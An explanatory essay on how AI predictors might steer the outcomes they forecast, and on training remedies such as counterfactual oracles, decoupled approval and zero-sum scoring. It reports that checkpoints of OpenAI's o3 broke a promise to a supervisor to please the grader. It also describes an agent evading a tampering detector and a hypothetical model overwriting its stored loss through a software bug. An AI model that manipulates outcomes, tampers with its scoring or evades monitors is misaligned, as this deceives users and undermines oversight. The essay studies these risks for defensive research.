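Demski raised the difficulty himself in *Partial Agency*. If some process rewards total performance, a learner that uses every channel should eventually beat one that ignores some, whatever the inner training process rewards. Hubinger added that a full agent could behave myopically for long enough to survive selection, and that a model that optimises everything may be simpler than one that leaves some effects out. Shah doubted that any handicap would last in a system able to reason, because a system that was really trying to maximise a simple function of the world's history could follow the same arguments and start using the channels it had ignored.

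Demski, by contrast, held that long-run behaviour depends on what the process rewards, not on which behaviour is simpler to begin with. If learners give up some reward to steer and others share the benefit, those that steer will eventually become rarer, even if they are common at first. He thought evolutionary methods might produce some far-sighted behaviour for a time, then lose it through mutation. He also stressed that his claim holds only while the rules of the process stay intact, and a sufficiently capable system might change them.

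The two sides were partly discussing different situations. Demski was interested in a learner with one continuous life, such as a robot that can't return to an earlier state and try again. He agreed that developers who can simulate the environment and rerun it can optimise from outside and so obtain full agency. Population-based training on separate simulated copies is close to the second case, and the experiments with it show that a myopic inner loop doesn't guarantee a myopic result.

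Whether selection favours steering by predictors depends largely on who benefits and when. If a recommender reshapes an audience it shares with its competitors, they benefit too but it alone bears the burden, so outer selection would do little to encourage this. A newspaper whose forecast makes a bank run nearly certain improves its own score the same week, so neither free-riding nor a short horizon would prevent selection for such forecasts.

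## Can a predictor trained without the incentive still steer outcomes?

Knowing which forecasts a training process makes more common isn't enough to tell us what the trained network will do afterwards, because its developers may stop training it and publish its forecasts, using it in situations that the training data never covered.

Suppose the newspaper's developers train its system by supervised gradient descent on an archive of weeks in which nobody published a forecast. A run happened in 25% of the weeks that resembled this one. The system's answers can't change the archive, so steering could not have improved its score there. But several calculations would fit the archive equally well. The table shows the forecasts three of them would produce once the newspaper starts publishing, using the earlier bank-run function and the quadratic rule.

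| What the model learned to report | Forecast on the archive | Forecast once published | True chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate in similar past weeks | 25% | 25% | 19.9% | 0.676 |
| A probability that will be accurate once printed | 25% | 10%, 60% or 90% | Same as the forecast | 0.820, 0.520 or 0.820 |
| Whatever will score best | 25% | 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

A model that optimizes its score also answers 25% on the archive, because honest forecasts get the best expected score under a strictly proper rule when forecasts don't affect outcomes. Testing the three on more archived weeks would not tell them apart.

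*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists this as one way a predictor could come to exploit its influence even though no gradient ran through that influence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of language models used as predictors, points out that historical data don't reward a model for taking its influence into account or for ignoring it, because they contain no case in which the model's own forecast changed an outcome, or in which it should have changed one but didn't. But the training text probably includes people and earlier models reasoning about how others will react to their predictions, and a language model could pick up that habit.

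### Why good behaviour in training leaves the goal open

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give the general argument. They consider trained models that are themselves optimisers, meaning that they search for outputs that do well by some internal objective. Developers choose the training objective, O_base, but they can't directly choose the internal one, O_mesa. If the model pursues its internal objective perfectly, training looks for parameters

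θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Here π_θ is the behaviour that parameters θ produce. The internal objective affects the training loss only through that behaviour, so the loss does not favour either of two models that behave identically on the training data.

Their example is a system that can press a button, which turns on a lamp ten seconds later. Nothing else turns on the lamp, and the training reward depends only on the lamp. A system whose goal is to press the button and one whose goal is to have the lamp on will both press as often as they can. Training selects by behaviour, so it doesn't favour either system, even though the ten-second delay before the reward is enough to work out that the reward comes from the lamp.

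A predictor trained on an archive can get the best expected score only by honestly reporting its belief. When its predictions are published, it can also improve its score by changing the event it is predicting.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe systems that behave well only because of a mistake. A cleaning robot might want as little stuff as possible to exist and wrongly believe that the dirt it collects is destroyed. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists. Similarly, a score-seeking predictor that didn't know that people read its forecasts would report honestly until it found out.

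It is unclear how likely any of this is. The argument assumes that the trained network searches for outputs according to some objective, but a network that simply maps accounts and depositors' moods to a probability may not search at all. Hubinger and colleagues say there is no complete theory of when the internal objective will differ from the training objective.

### Manipulating the loss itself

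In a comment on *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai applied this worry to supervised learning. Dai suggested that gradient descent could produce a model that manipulates the current answer or the loss, even if it does not produce one that manipulates future questions. Dai imagined a model whose goal is a low number in the memory location that stores its computed loss. Such a model would give good answers to a very wide range of questions. But once it understood its computer well enough, it might output a string that exploits a bug in the software reading its answers and overwrites the loss or the stored correct answer.

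Another participant would have been very surprised to see this, because learned goals should be simple and easy to state in terms of the model's inputs, much as evolution gave people an aversion to pain rather than a concern for spreading their DNA. Dai replied that with diverse enough data, a model with a simpler goal would do worse than one whose goal was based on the stored loss, so enough further training might still produce the second kind of model. A third commenter suggested that the goal could shift after training. A model might at first aim for accurate answers, detect that they always match the contents of a certain memory location, and gradually switch to aiming for those contents.

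Steering a bank run requires much less than this. The model needs only a goal that refers to its score and an understanding that depositors read the newspaper, not knowledge of its hardware or a software bug. Dai also thought tampering would become attractive when there was a limit to how far better answers could reduce the loss. Forecasting uncertain events always has such a limit, since even a perfect forecast of an event with a 60% chance scores only 0.52 on average.

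### Would further training remove the tendency?

A more reassuring argument comes from a discussion of counterfactual oracles, which learn only from occasions when nobody reads their answers. Models probably have parameters that control how far ahead they look. If so, a model that sacrifices present accuracy for later gains is not at a local minimum of the present loss, because looking slightly less far ahead would lower that loss. Gradient descent should keep reducing how far ahead the model looks until it is fully myopic.

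Suppose the best present forecast of some quantity is 0, and a forecast of v adds v² to the present loss but reduces the loss on the next question by 2bv. A parameter w sets how much weight the model gives the next question, so the model outputs the v that minimises v² − 2wbv, which is v = wb. The present loss is then w²b², whose slope with respect to w is 2wb². That slope is positive whenever w is positive and b isn't zero, so training on the present loss lowers w. If b is 1 and the step size is 0.05, w falls from 1 to about 0.35 after ten updates and 0.12 after twenty.

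If b is zero throughout training, however, the slope is zero too. When the model trains on an archive, no forecast can make a later question easier, so w doesn't affect the loss and training leaves w unchanged. The parameter starts to matter after the developers publish the forecasts, and by then they may have stopped training. Another participant in the discussion raised a similar concern about reinforcement learning, where training gives no credit for anything after an episode ends. If the real world continues past that point, a model that learned to plan within an episode might keep planning beyond it.

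The argument also assumes that farsightedness can be reduced gradually. If removing it required several parts of the network to change together, and changing only some of them raised the loss, gradient descent could get stuck. A model that behaved myopically whenever it classified its situation as training would lose no accuracy in training, so the loss would provide no gradient against its farsightedness.

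If the developers keep training on published forecasts, supervised learning pushes against some of the system's influence on the event being forecast. A system that publishes a 100% forecast of a run on the bank causes a 94.6% chance of one, so the average slope of its score is 4(0.946 − 1), or about −0.22, and training lowers the forecast. This pressure disappears at 90%, because that forecast is accurate. A model that searched the accurate forecasts and published the one with the best score would never receive a systematic correction, even if it always chose 90% over 60%. Live supervised training can therefore correct exaggerated forecasts without stopping the model from steering outcomes through its choice among accurate ones.

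### Does a predictor have to know itself?

All this assumes that the model connects its own output with what happens next, which John Maxwell doubted. In "The Dualist Predict-O-Matic", he compared learning algorithms to dualists, who treat the mind as separate from the physical world. A network learns patterns from records of its own behaviour as it would from any other records, and he thought it would need special code to do anything else.

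If such a machine tried to model the forecaster in detail, it would have to simulate a forecaster simulating a forecaster, and so on. Maxwell expected it to run out of computing power or use a rough description instead, such as "this thing is usually right". He offered $100 for a clear account of how this could go wrong.

One commenter replied that training favours simple models, and that a predictor that had to model itself would be simpler if it reused its prediction machinery for this instead of storing the same information twice. The commenter thought that this reuse amounted to self-awareness. Maxwell answered that using the same information for two things doesn't require recognising that they are the same thing. Someone can assume that all staplers work the same way without thinking that they are all the same stapler. The two did not reach agreement.

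Another commenter argued that training would select for models that accounted for their own influence, because those models' predictions would come true. The commenter was assuming training on the results of live predictions, while Maxwell was assuming a fixed dataset. The commenter agreed that a model trained on data it couldn't affect, and then frozen, probably wouldn't look for fixed points.

In live training, even a supervised learner can reduce its error by modelling its influence. In the earlier profit example, a forecaster that ignores its influence announces 6 and is wrong by 1.8, while one that allows for it announces 10.5 and is exactly right. Supervised training would favour the second for its accuracy, but it wouldn't favour one fixed point over another.

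A further objection was that a predictor could steer outcomes using only a rough description of itself. Suppose the newspaper's system describes itself as "a box that always prints the accurate forecast with the highest chance of a run". Asked about the bank, it works out that such a box would print 90%, that depositors would react, and that the chance of a run would then be 90%. It prints 90%, which confirms the description. The system doesn't need to simulate itself in detail or have causing a run as a goal. The commenter's own example involved a box that maximised paperclips.

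### Maxwell's concession

In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell accepted that a machine without self-awareness could still arrive at fixed points. The machine might assume that some forecaster, either itself or a rival, is always right. If it models the future by revising inconsistent parts, it will rule out any future in which that forecaster is wrong. It changes the forecast to match the outcome, works out how people would react to the new forecast, and repeats this until the forecast and outcome agree.

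Nested simulations could have the same result. If the innermost simulated forecaster crashes and announces nothing, the one simulating it predicts what happens without an announcement, the next predicts what happens after that prediction, and so on. For the company, each layer would bring the answer closer to 10.5, just as each year's forecast did. Users could also cause this by repeatedly asking the same question while the machine takes account of its last answer.

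When a reader asked for more detail, Maxwell became less sure that the revising process would reach a fixed point. Changing the forecast to fit the outcome might make another part of the story less plausible, so the search could get stuck. He still thought a good search would tend to find a fixed point, because stories in which a trusted forecaster is right are among the most plausible. He gave the example of beam search, which extends many stories at once and drops the unlikely ones. If each story started with a different forecast, the search would drop those in which the forecast proved false, leaving only self-fulfilling prophecies.

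All of these routes make a predictor more likely to find accurate forecasts of events it influences, even if it isn't aiming for a better score. But we can't tell from them which accurate forecast it will give.

### Searching among accurate answers

Treutlein and Hudson describe that choice as a game between two parts of a predictor. One part chooses the report p to maximise S(p, q), and the other chooses the belief q to minimise (q − f(p))². Each treats the other's choice as fixed. The report p is a fixed point exactly when neither part can do better by changing only its own choice. Training on historical data could produce a predictor like this, because such training rewards matching the report to the belief but never rewards changing the outcome.

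If the two parts take turns, the bank forecast moves as it does under repeated retraining, towards 10% if it starts below 60% and towards 90% if it starts above. If the reporting part instead moves first and anticipates how the belief will respond, it maximises S(p, f(p)) and reports 100%. So the same two parts can produce an honest forecast or a manipulative one, depending on whether one of them anticipates the other's response.

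*Conditioning Predictive Models* raises more concern about this search. A model whose only objective is the accuracy of its present forecast still has an incentive to find a fixed point where its forecast makes the result almost certain. If people trade on its forecasts of share prices, for example, it could predict a fall that happens because they sell in response. People may refuse to act on a forecast that would lead to an obviously bad outcome, but this favours outcomes that look good to them, whether or not they are good. Refusal can also fail when people act separately. Shareholders might all prefer the price to rise, but each is still better off selling after reading that it will fall.

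These concerns apply to a model that ranks fixed points by expected score. A model that stops at the first accurate answer it finds also influences the bank's future, but its search doesn't systematically favor certainty. Training on an archive doesn't determine which of these searches a model will learn, if it learns to search at all.

### When a myopic goal leads to farsighted behaviour

A model that optimizes only its present score may still act as if it were optimizing later ones. *Open Problems in Myopia*, which Hubinger co-wrote, illustrates this with a button that gives an agent 1 point now and takes 10 points from it in the next episode. A myopic agent should press it. But suppose the button instead takes the 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, and the agent is uncertain which step it is on. If it assigns more than a 10% probability to being past step 1,000, pressing lowers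 its expected present reward.

The agent may also reason that its predecessor thinks exactly as it does. If it presses the button, its predecessor probably pressed too, which leaves the agent with 1 − 10 = −9 points. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, and it has 0. Decision theorists dispute whether this is a good reason to refrain, since the agent can't change what its predecessor did.

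Suppose a predictor answers two linked questions and can't tell which one it is answering. This could happen if users fed its answers back in as part of later questions, a case that *Conditioning Predictive Models* mentions. A slightly worse answer adds 0.25 to the loss on either question, but a worse answer to the earlier question also reduces the loss on the later one by 1. If both answers come from the same reasoning, choosing the worse answer lowers the expected loss on the present question by 0.25, so the predictor would steer even if it aimed only to reduce its loss on that question.

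This behaviour requires a model whose goal is a good score and which treats its own choice as evidence about what its copies choose. A model that reports its beliefs would gain nothing from it. Live supervised training would also discourage the behaviour, because each worse answer raises the present loss by 0.25 and the gradient leaves out the later reduction in loss. But as with farsightedness, training on an archive would never elicit the behaviour.

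### Experiments on language models

No published experiment appears to test directly whether language models anticipate the effects of their own forecasts and choose forecasts accordingly. But recent work addresses two parts of the question: whether models pursue a score in cases their training didn't cover, and how well they can predict themselves.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied whether models follow the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, when it conflicts with what their developers want. The grader usually rewards what developers want, so the team at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what the models believed about each. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership preferred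 the opposite, and the other copy's documents reversed this. If the copies then behaved differently, the difference showed whether the model followed the grader or the leadership.

They applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

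| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before this fine-tuning, so the larger change was the drop in that rate when the model believed the grader rewarded honesty. The grader's influence on harmless coding-style choices also grew over training, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. In a separate comparison, Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, another open model,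 the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

Højmark and colleagues partly validated the method by training three models to please a known authority, and the test identified the right authority in most cases. But a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. The evidence of growth over training comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways.

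The results make score-seeking more plausible in predictors trained with reinforcement learning, because the late checkpoint acted on new beliefs about what would earn reward. They provide much less evidence about a network trained only by supervised learning on an archive. The forecasters that Turtel and colleagues trained fall in between, since they learned from a score, but on events they couldn't affect. None of Højmark and colleagues' tests involved a forecast that could change the outcome it predicted.

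The evidence on self-knowledge is closer to Maxwell's original picture. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models did things such as giving in to pushback or misusing a tool, across nine evaluations, and asked the models to predict those rates. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, or 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. A model's answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour just as well (0.28), and other models' answers about themselves were at least as good a guide. The most advanced models showed no detectable advantage in knowledge specific to themselves.

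Experiments published in 2025 had been more encouraging. Models fine-tuned on facts about their own behaviour predicted it better than other models could, though they struggled when the behaviour involved a long output such as a story. Blandfort and Pawar found that such training could teach narrow self-predictions, but the gains didn't transfer broadly, and the training changed the behaviour the model was being trained to predict.

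Poor self-knowledge is limited protection against steering. To anticipate a bank run, a model needs to know only that the newspaper will print its answer and that depositors react to printed forecasts. It could infer both from general knowledge about AI systems and banks, without knowing its own quirks.

A direct test could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues by training two copies of a forecasting model on documents about the same bank that differ only in whether depositors read the forecasts. If both copies forecast a 25% chance of a run, the model would be ignoring its influence. If the copy trained to expect that depositors read its forecasts moved to 10% or 90%, that would suggest the model chooses forecasts for accuracy, while a move to 100% would suggest it chooses them for score. The researchers could then vary what the model is taught about the scoring rule, adding a bonus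 of 1 for weeks with a run in one version and for weeks without a run in another. Neither bonus should affect an honest forecast, but a score-seeking model would forecast 100% under the first and about 2% under the second.

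## Which changes to training weaken the pressure?

The most direct remedy is to train only on outcomes that the forecast could not have influenced. An archive of past events meets this condition, but it goes out of date. Training on it also does not settle how a model will behave once people read its forecasts.

### Scoring only the answers nobody saw

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed the counterfactual oracle, which keeps learning from new events but only from answers that nobody read. Suppose the newspaper's system produces a forecast each week, and the software then makes a random draw to decide whether anyone will see it. In 19 weeks out of 20, the software ends the round with a reward of zero before the newspaper prints the forecast. In the remaining week, called an "erasure", the software hides the forecast from everyone, waits to see whether the bank suffers a run, scores the forecast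 automatically and updates the system.

The expected reward is the chance of an erasure times the expected score given an erasure. After an erasure, depositors can't react to the forecast, so the chance of a run doesn't depend on it. A strictly proper scoring rule therefore rewards honesty again, and the best forecast is the chance of a run if nobody reads the forecast.

If runs happen in 25% of the weeks when the newspaper prints no forecast, the system learns to answer 25%. It gives the same answer in weeks when the newspaper does print the forecast, because it can't distinguish them from the others. Under the earlier bank-run function, the chance of a run falls to 19.9% when depositors read a forecast of 25%. The printed forecast is therefore about five points too high, though it would have been right if the newspaper had printed nothing.

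Armstrong and O'Rourke saw the same gap when they trained a small neural network on 26 fictional companies, whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 when no forecast was published. The error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones. Publishing a correct "silent" forecast, which predicts a company's profit if no forecast is published, raises that profit to 1.3 times the forecast, so the typical error across the 26 companies is about 4.4.

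Whether this matters depends on the reader, since a depositor wants to know what will happen, but a bank supervisor may prefer to know what would happen if nobody intervened. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that lead people to prevent the predicted harm.

Random erasure also distinguishes between models that behave identically on an archive. A model that looks for self-confirming forecasts might answer 25% on the archive and 90% once the newspaper publishes its forecasts. Under random erasure, it has to answer before the software randomly decides whether to hide the forecast. If it answers 90% and the software hides the answer, the forecast scores −0.22 on average, against 0.625 for the honest 25%, and training corrects the model. Wei Dai's post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random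 selection of training episodes* treats this unpredictability as an essential part of the design. If the model could guess which weeks' forecasts the software would hide, it could forecast honestly only in those weeks.

The scheme has several drawbacks. With one erasure in 20 weeks, the newspaper's system gets two or three scored forecasts a year, although one erasure can cover many questions. Readers may miss the forecast they most needed. The software must also be able to find the right answer in an erased round. To learn whether a medical treatment works, for example, someone has to try it even though nobody has read the prediction.

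The newspaper also can't fill the gap by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be learning about a world where people read the second's answer. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that this could happen by accident if several groups built counterfactual oracles without coordinating their erasures. Suppose two forecasters each independently erase 10% of their answers about the company that makes 6 when nobody publishes a forecast. When one erases its answer, the other still publishes 90% of the time. If both learn from their own erased rounds, their forecasts work out to about 9.5, much closer to the self-confirming 10.5 than to 6. Using the same random draw to decide when both erase their answers would fix this.

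Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. This makes it hard for the oracle to hide a persuasive message in an answer. It does little to prevent a self-confirming prediction about the bank, since an oracle that can say only "10%" or "90%" can still cause a run. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend the design for questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it.

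### Leaving the influence out of the update

A stop-gradient lets the newspaper print every forecast and learn from every outcome. Ordinary supervised training already has one, which is why it tends to settle at fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that such a predictor could be safer because the training procedure doesn't choose the fixed point to serve a goal. However, the procedure also doesn't favor good fixed points, such as 10% instead of 90% for the bank.

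A similar result holds in a model of prediction markets. If each trader has only a small weight in the market, the equilibrium forecast is close to a fixed point, presumably because no trader can gain much by influencing the outcome.

Reinforcement learning needs a different method because the recorded score already includes the forecast's effect. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses a related problem, in which an agent can interfere with the feedback that trains it. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one, and asks a supervisor to rate the other. The update uses only that rating.

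Suppose that carrying out a adds some amount c to whatever rating the agent receives, and that c doesn't depend on which action the agent asked about. If δ(k) is the true rating, the average policy-gradient update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)].

The last term splits into a product of two averages because the agent drew a and k independently. One of these, the average of ∇log π(k), is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so the tampering adds nothing to the average update. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a and k are the same action, so an action that inflates its own rating becomes more common.

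Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D room where agents collect apples. The simulation stores each rating as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
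| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had no reason to tamper, so its 6% tampering rate is probably accidental. Most of the improvement came from using approval. A supervisor's rating accounts for an action's later consequences, so the agent could train on the immediate rating alone and had no incentive to set up chances to tamper later. Decoupling removed most or all of the remaining tampering. But adding a penalty from a trained tampering detector to ordinary reinforcement learning left tampering at 84%, because the agent learned to move the blocks in small steps that the detector missed.

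These results are averages of only two runs per method. The ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, which stood in for a supervisor who judges actions very well. A real supervisor would need to know enough to approve the right actions in advance, which is difficult if people want the system because it forecasts better than they do.

A newspaper could adapt the idea without a supervisor by drawing two forecasts, printing one, and scoring the other against the outcome. The scored forecast doesn't affect the outcome, so on average the update treats the outcome as fixed. Uesato and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case, because a change in the outcome raises the score of some forecasts and lowers that of others. Suppose the system prints either 60% or 90% for the bank. Plain REINFORCE always shifts it towards 90%. With the two draws, the update shifts it towards whichever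 forecast it already prints more often, so the starting point determines which forecast it learns, as in supervised training.

Both methods change only how a single learner updates, so a developer who then keeps the system with the best live record is again selecting for influence. Subscribers who choose a newspaper by its record do the same, and *Joint Scoring Rules* lists economic competition and population-based training as ways the problem can return. Context swapping wouldn't help with the bank, but comparing systems only on erased weeks would, because no forecast influenced the outcomes in those weeks.

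### Changing the scoring rule

Another approach is to let the predictor maximise its expected score, but to look for a scoring rule under which it gains nothing by misreporting. For a yes-or-no event, the earlier limit on the error in the report with the highest expected score was L · |g(p)/g′(p)|, where L is the steepest slope of f and g(p) is the stake. Oesterheld and colleagues prove (Theorem 5) that, for any L, some scoring rule makes this limit as small as one likes.

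An exponential stake limits the error. If g(p) = e^(Kp), then g(p)/g′(p) is 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most L/K. For the concert, L is 0.2, so K = 20 keeps the error to at most one point. The forecast with the highest expected score falls from 76.7% under the quadratic rule to 71.25%, which makes the true chance of selling out 70.25%.

The drawback is that the rule penalizes mistakes very unevenly. With K = 20, the penalty for a small misreport near 67% is about 28 times the penalty for the same misreport near 50%. In the bank example, the slope of f reaches about 1.2, so the same guarantee requires a K of about 125, which raises the ratio to about a billion. A system trained on such a score would have almost no incentive to get forecasts near 50% right. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for forecasts near two thirds and a few cents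 for forecasts near one half.

By Theorem 6, any proper scoring rule that keeps the error below ε must vary its penalties by a factor that grows exponentially as ε shrinks or L rises. This holds even when considering only probabilities between 25% and 75%.

An accurate forecast may still be manipulative. With the exponential rule and K = 125, the best forecast for the bank is about 91%, which is within half a point of the truth. The stake is always positive, so the rule rewards the predictor for a run. A mirror-image rule with the stake −e^(−Kp) leads to a forecast of about 9.5%. A developer who knows that a run is bad could choose that rule, but that would build a preference about outcomes into the score.

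With three or more outcomes, even the accuracy guarantee fails. Theorem 7 shows that for every L above zero there is some error that no proper scoring rule can rule out, and that for weak influence this error is at least proportional to L. So if a newspaper forecasts the chances of "no run", "a run the bank survives" and "failure", no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily high accuracy. The theorem still applies if the forecast is split into yes-or-no questions and the scores are added up, because the total is itself a proper score for the three-outcome forecast.

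Chan drops the scoring rule. His expert receives the same payment whatever happens, minus the audit fine for reporting a probability different from the event's original one. Influencing the event no longer changes the expert's pay, so the expert does best by reporting the original probability.

Chan admits that his fine assumes an audit that somehow reflects the true probability, although a wrong forecast can look as plausible as a right one. Erasures are one answer to both this problem and his doubt about how to fine an algorithm. If the software scores hidden forecasts by squared error and gives no reward otherwise, the expected penalty is the squared distance from the original probability plus an amount the forecast can't change. This is Chan's rule with a quadratic fine, but nobody has to know the original probability to apply it.

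### Forecasting under stated conditions

A predictor can sometimes avoid influencing its own target by answering a different question. Boeken and colleagues study a scheme in which the predictor gives a separate probability of the target outcome for each value of an intermediate variable, such as what policymakers decide to do.

Suppose that, in an epidemic, policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds 50%, and distancing always prevents them. No single forecast is then accurate. But the forecaster can predict many infections without distancing and few with it, and both predictions are correct whatever the policymakers do after reading them.

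Conditional forecasting requires the forecast to affect the outcome only through the stated condition. Boeken and colleagues call the target "forecast-invariant" if, once the condition is known, the forecast makes no difference to the outcome's probability. They prove that if we know only which variables can affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the condition blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome.

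Even when a correct forecast exists, it may not get the best score, as in the earlier example of the firm choosing between two plans. The paper proposes two ways to repair the score.

One change is to reward the forecaster for the decision maker's outcome, plus a small bonus for accuracy. In the example, plan A had a 50% chance of success and plan B 25%. Suppose the forecaster receives 1 for a success, plus 0.2 times an accuracy score between 0 and 1 (here, 1 minus the squared error). Honest forecasts lead the firm to plan A and give an average reward of 0.65. Forecasting only 20% for plan A leads the firm to plan B and gives about 0.41. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works if the target is forecast-invariant, the decision maker chooses the plan that looks best given the forecast, and the bonus is smaller than the gap in expected benefit between any two plans. The forecast with the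 highest expected reward is then correct for the chosen plan and leads the firm to choose the better plan.

The forecaster now has a direct stake in the outcome, though, and someone has to specify what counts as a good outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* argues that this is often hard, and that rewarding the forecaster for results can also fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or how honestly they report their preferences.

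The other repair subtracts the part of the score that reflects uncertainty. For a yes-or-no event under a single condition, the penalty is

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1),

where p is the forecast and r is the share of n observed cases in which the event happened. On average this equals the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability it produced, so making the event more certain brings no benefit. The method doesn't need forecast-invariance, only the existence of a correct forecast. If it could be applied to the ordinary bank forecast, 10%, 60% and 90% would all have an expected penalty of zero, and 100%, the best forecast under the quadratic rule, would have one of about 0.003. The predictor would have no reason to exaggerate and no reason to prefer one accurate forecast to another.

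The formula needs at least two outcomes (n ≥ 2) that follow the same forecast under the same condition. A navigation service could collect those for a busy road, but a newspaper making forecasts about one bank could not.

Boeken and colleagues also show that if the target is forecast-invariant and every condition has some chance of arising whatever the forecast, a single round of fitting gives a correct forecast that further retraining won't change. This assumes the model can represent the right answer and has enough data to find it. They concede that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. In the bank example, conditioning on whether the central bank offers a guarantee would leave depositors free to react directly to the newspaper. Conditioning on how many depositors withdraw their money would block that path, but the forecast would then add little to what readers already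 knew.

### Making predictors compete

Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* also uses conditional forecasts, but its method doesn't need repeated outcomes or a list of what the decision maker wants. At least two predictors forecast the result of each option, and each one's reward is its own accuracy score minus the average accuracy score of the others. If a predictor steers the decision maker towards an option that is easy to forecast, the others' accuracy scores rise as much as its own, so its reward doesn't change.

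Suppose two predictors both report 20% for plan A and 25% for plan B, so the firm picks plan B. Both forecasts for plan B are right, and each predictor scores zero. If one of them instead reports the true 50% for plan A, and the firm judges each plan by the more favourable forecast, the firm switches to plan A. The accurate predictor then beats its rival by 0.09 on average under the Brier score, so either predictor can gain by correcting the false forecast they share. Overstating plan B would not help a predictor, because the firm would choose plan B and the rival could win by forecasting it correctly.

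Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this game, the firm takes its preferred option and all the predictors forecast that option honestly. Among rules that treat all outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to get the result by accident. The guarantee is weaker for forecasts about options the firm rejects, because nobody scores them. The firm can extend the guarantee to every option it might take by sometimes choosing at random, and it never has to risk an option it considers disastrous.

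The options also have to be described in enough detail. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks which restaurant to visit but not what to order. The forecast for a restaurant can then affect which dish the professor chooses, so the prediction can again influence the outcome. Adding detail multiplies the options, but the predictors can compare one half of the list with the other and repeat this with the better half, so about ten comparisons are enough for a thousand options.

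Hudson tested zero-sum training in a simulation where a decision maker had eight options and eight possible outcomes. The experiment deliberately included the forecast's effect on the decision in the gradient, so training rewarded manipulation. Models trained without any remedy predicted the chosen option's outcome more accurately than any others. But their accuracy across all eight options rose and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's benefit stopped growing. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all eight options and the decision maker's benefit both kept improving.

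In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Training a model against an exact copy of itself produces nearly the same updates as blocking the gradient through the decision, and it worked about as well. The manipulation disappeared faster and more completely when Hudson used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two different forecasts from one model. Hudson suspects this version led the decision maker to try a wider range of options.

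The results held up under several changes, including a different scoring rule and more than two predictors. But they all come from one artificial environment, and the proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. The dropout experiment is weak evidence that some disagreement between predictors does no harm, but two forecasts from one network probably differ much less than forecasts from rival companies with different data.

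### Predictors with no interest in the outcome

Some proposals aim for a predictor that wouldn't steer outcomes even if it were very good at planning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an oracle that chooses its answers by planning in a model of the world where answers can be erased before anyone reads them, although in reality its users receive every answer. The oracle has no reason to manipulate them, because in that model it earns its score only when nobody reads its answer. The drawback is presumably that there are no real erasures to use in checking whether the model correctly predicts what happens when an answer goes unread.

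The AI safety researcher Alex Turner questioned the assumption behind all such designs in a comment on Dai's post. A physical machine computes the score, and the oracle's output can in principle affect that machine. Turner argued that relying on a scorer that is hard to hack has the same weakness as relying on a secure box, since the system inside is still trying to get out. Dai replied that a simple program comparing two stored numbers offers much less to exploit than a human reader.

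After further exchanges, Dai decided that a secure scorer wasn't enough, because a predictor might still change the correct answer to match its own. A safe predictor would have to minimise its error while acting as if it couldn't influence the correct answer, even when it could. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and asked whether training could be made to produce it. Erased rounds can't distinguish it from an unsafe predictor unless they include a chance to tamper.

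Dai also pointed out a problem that remains even if the oracle never influences anything. It might predict that a hostile government or another AI system will take control of its scoring before the result comes in. The answer with the best expected score would then be the one that party wanted to reward, and the oracle's users would take it for a forecast.
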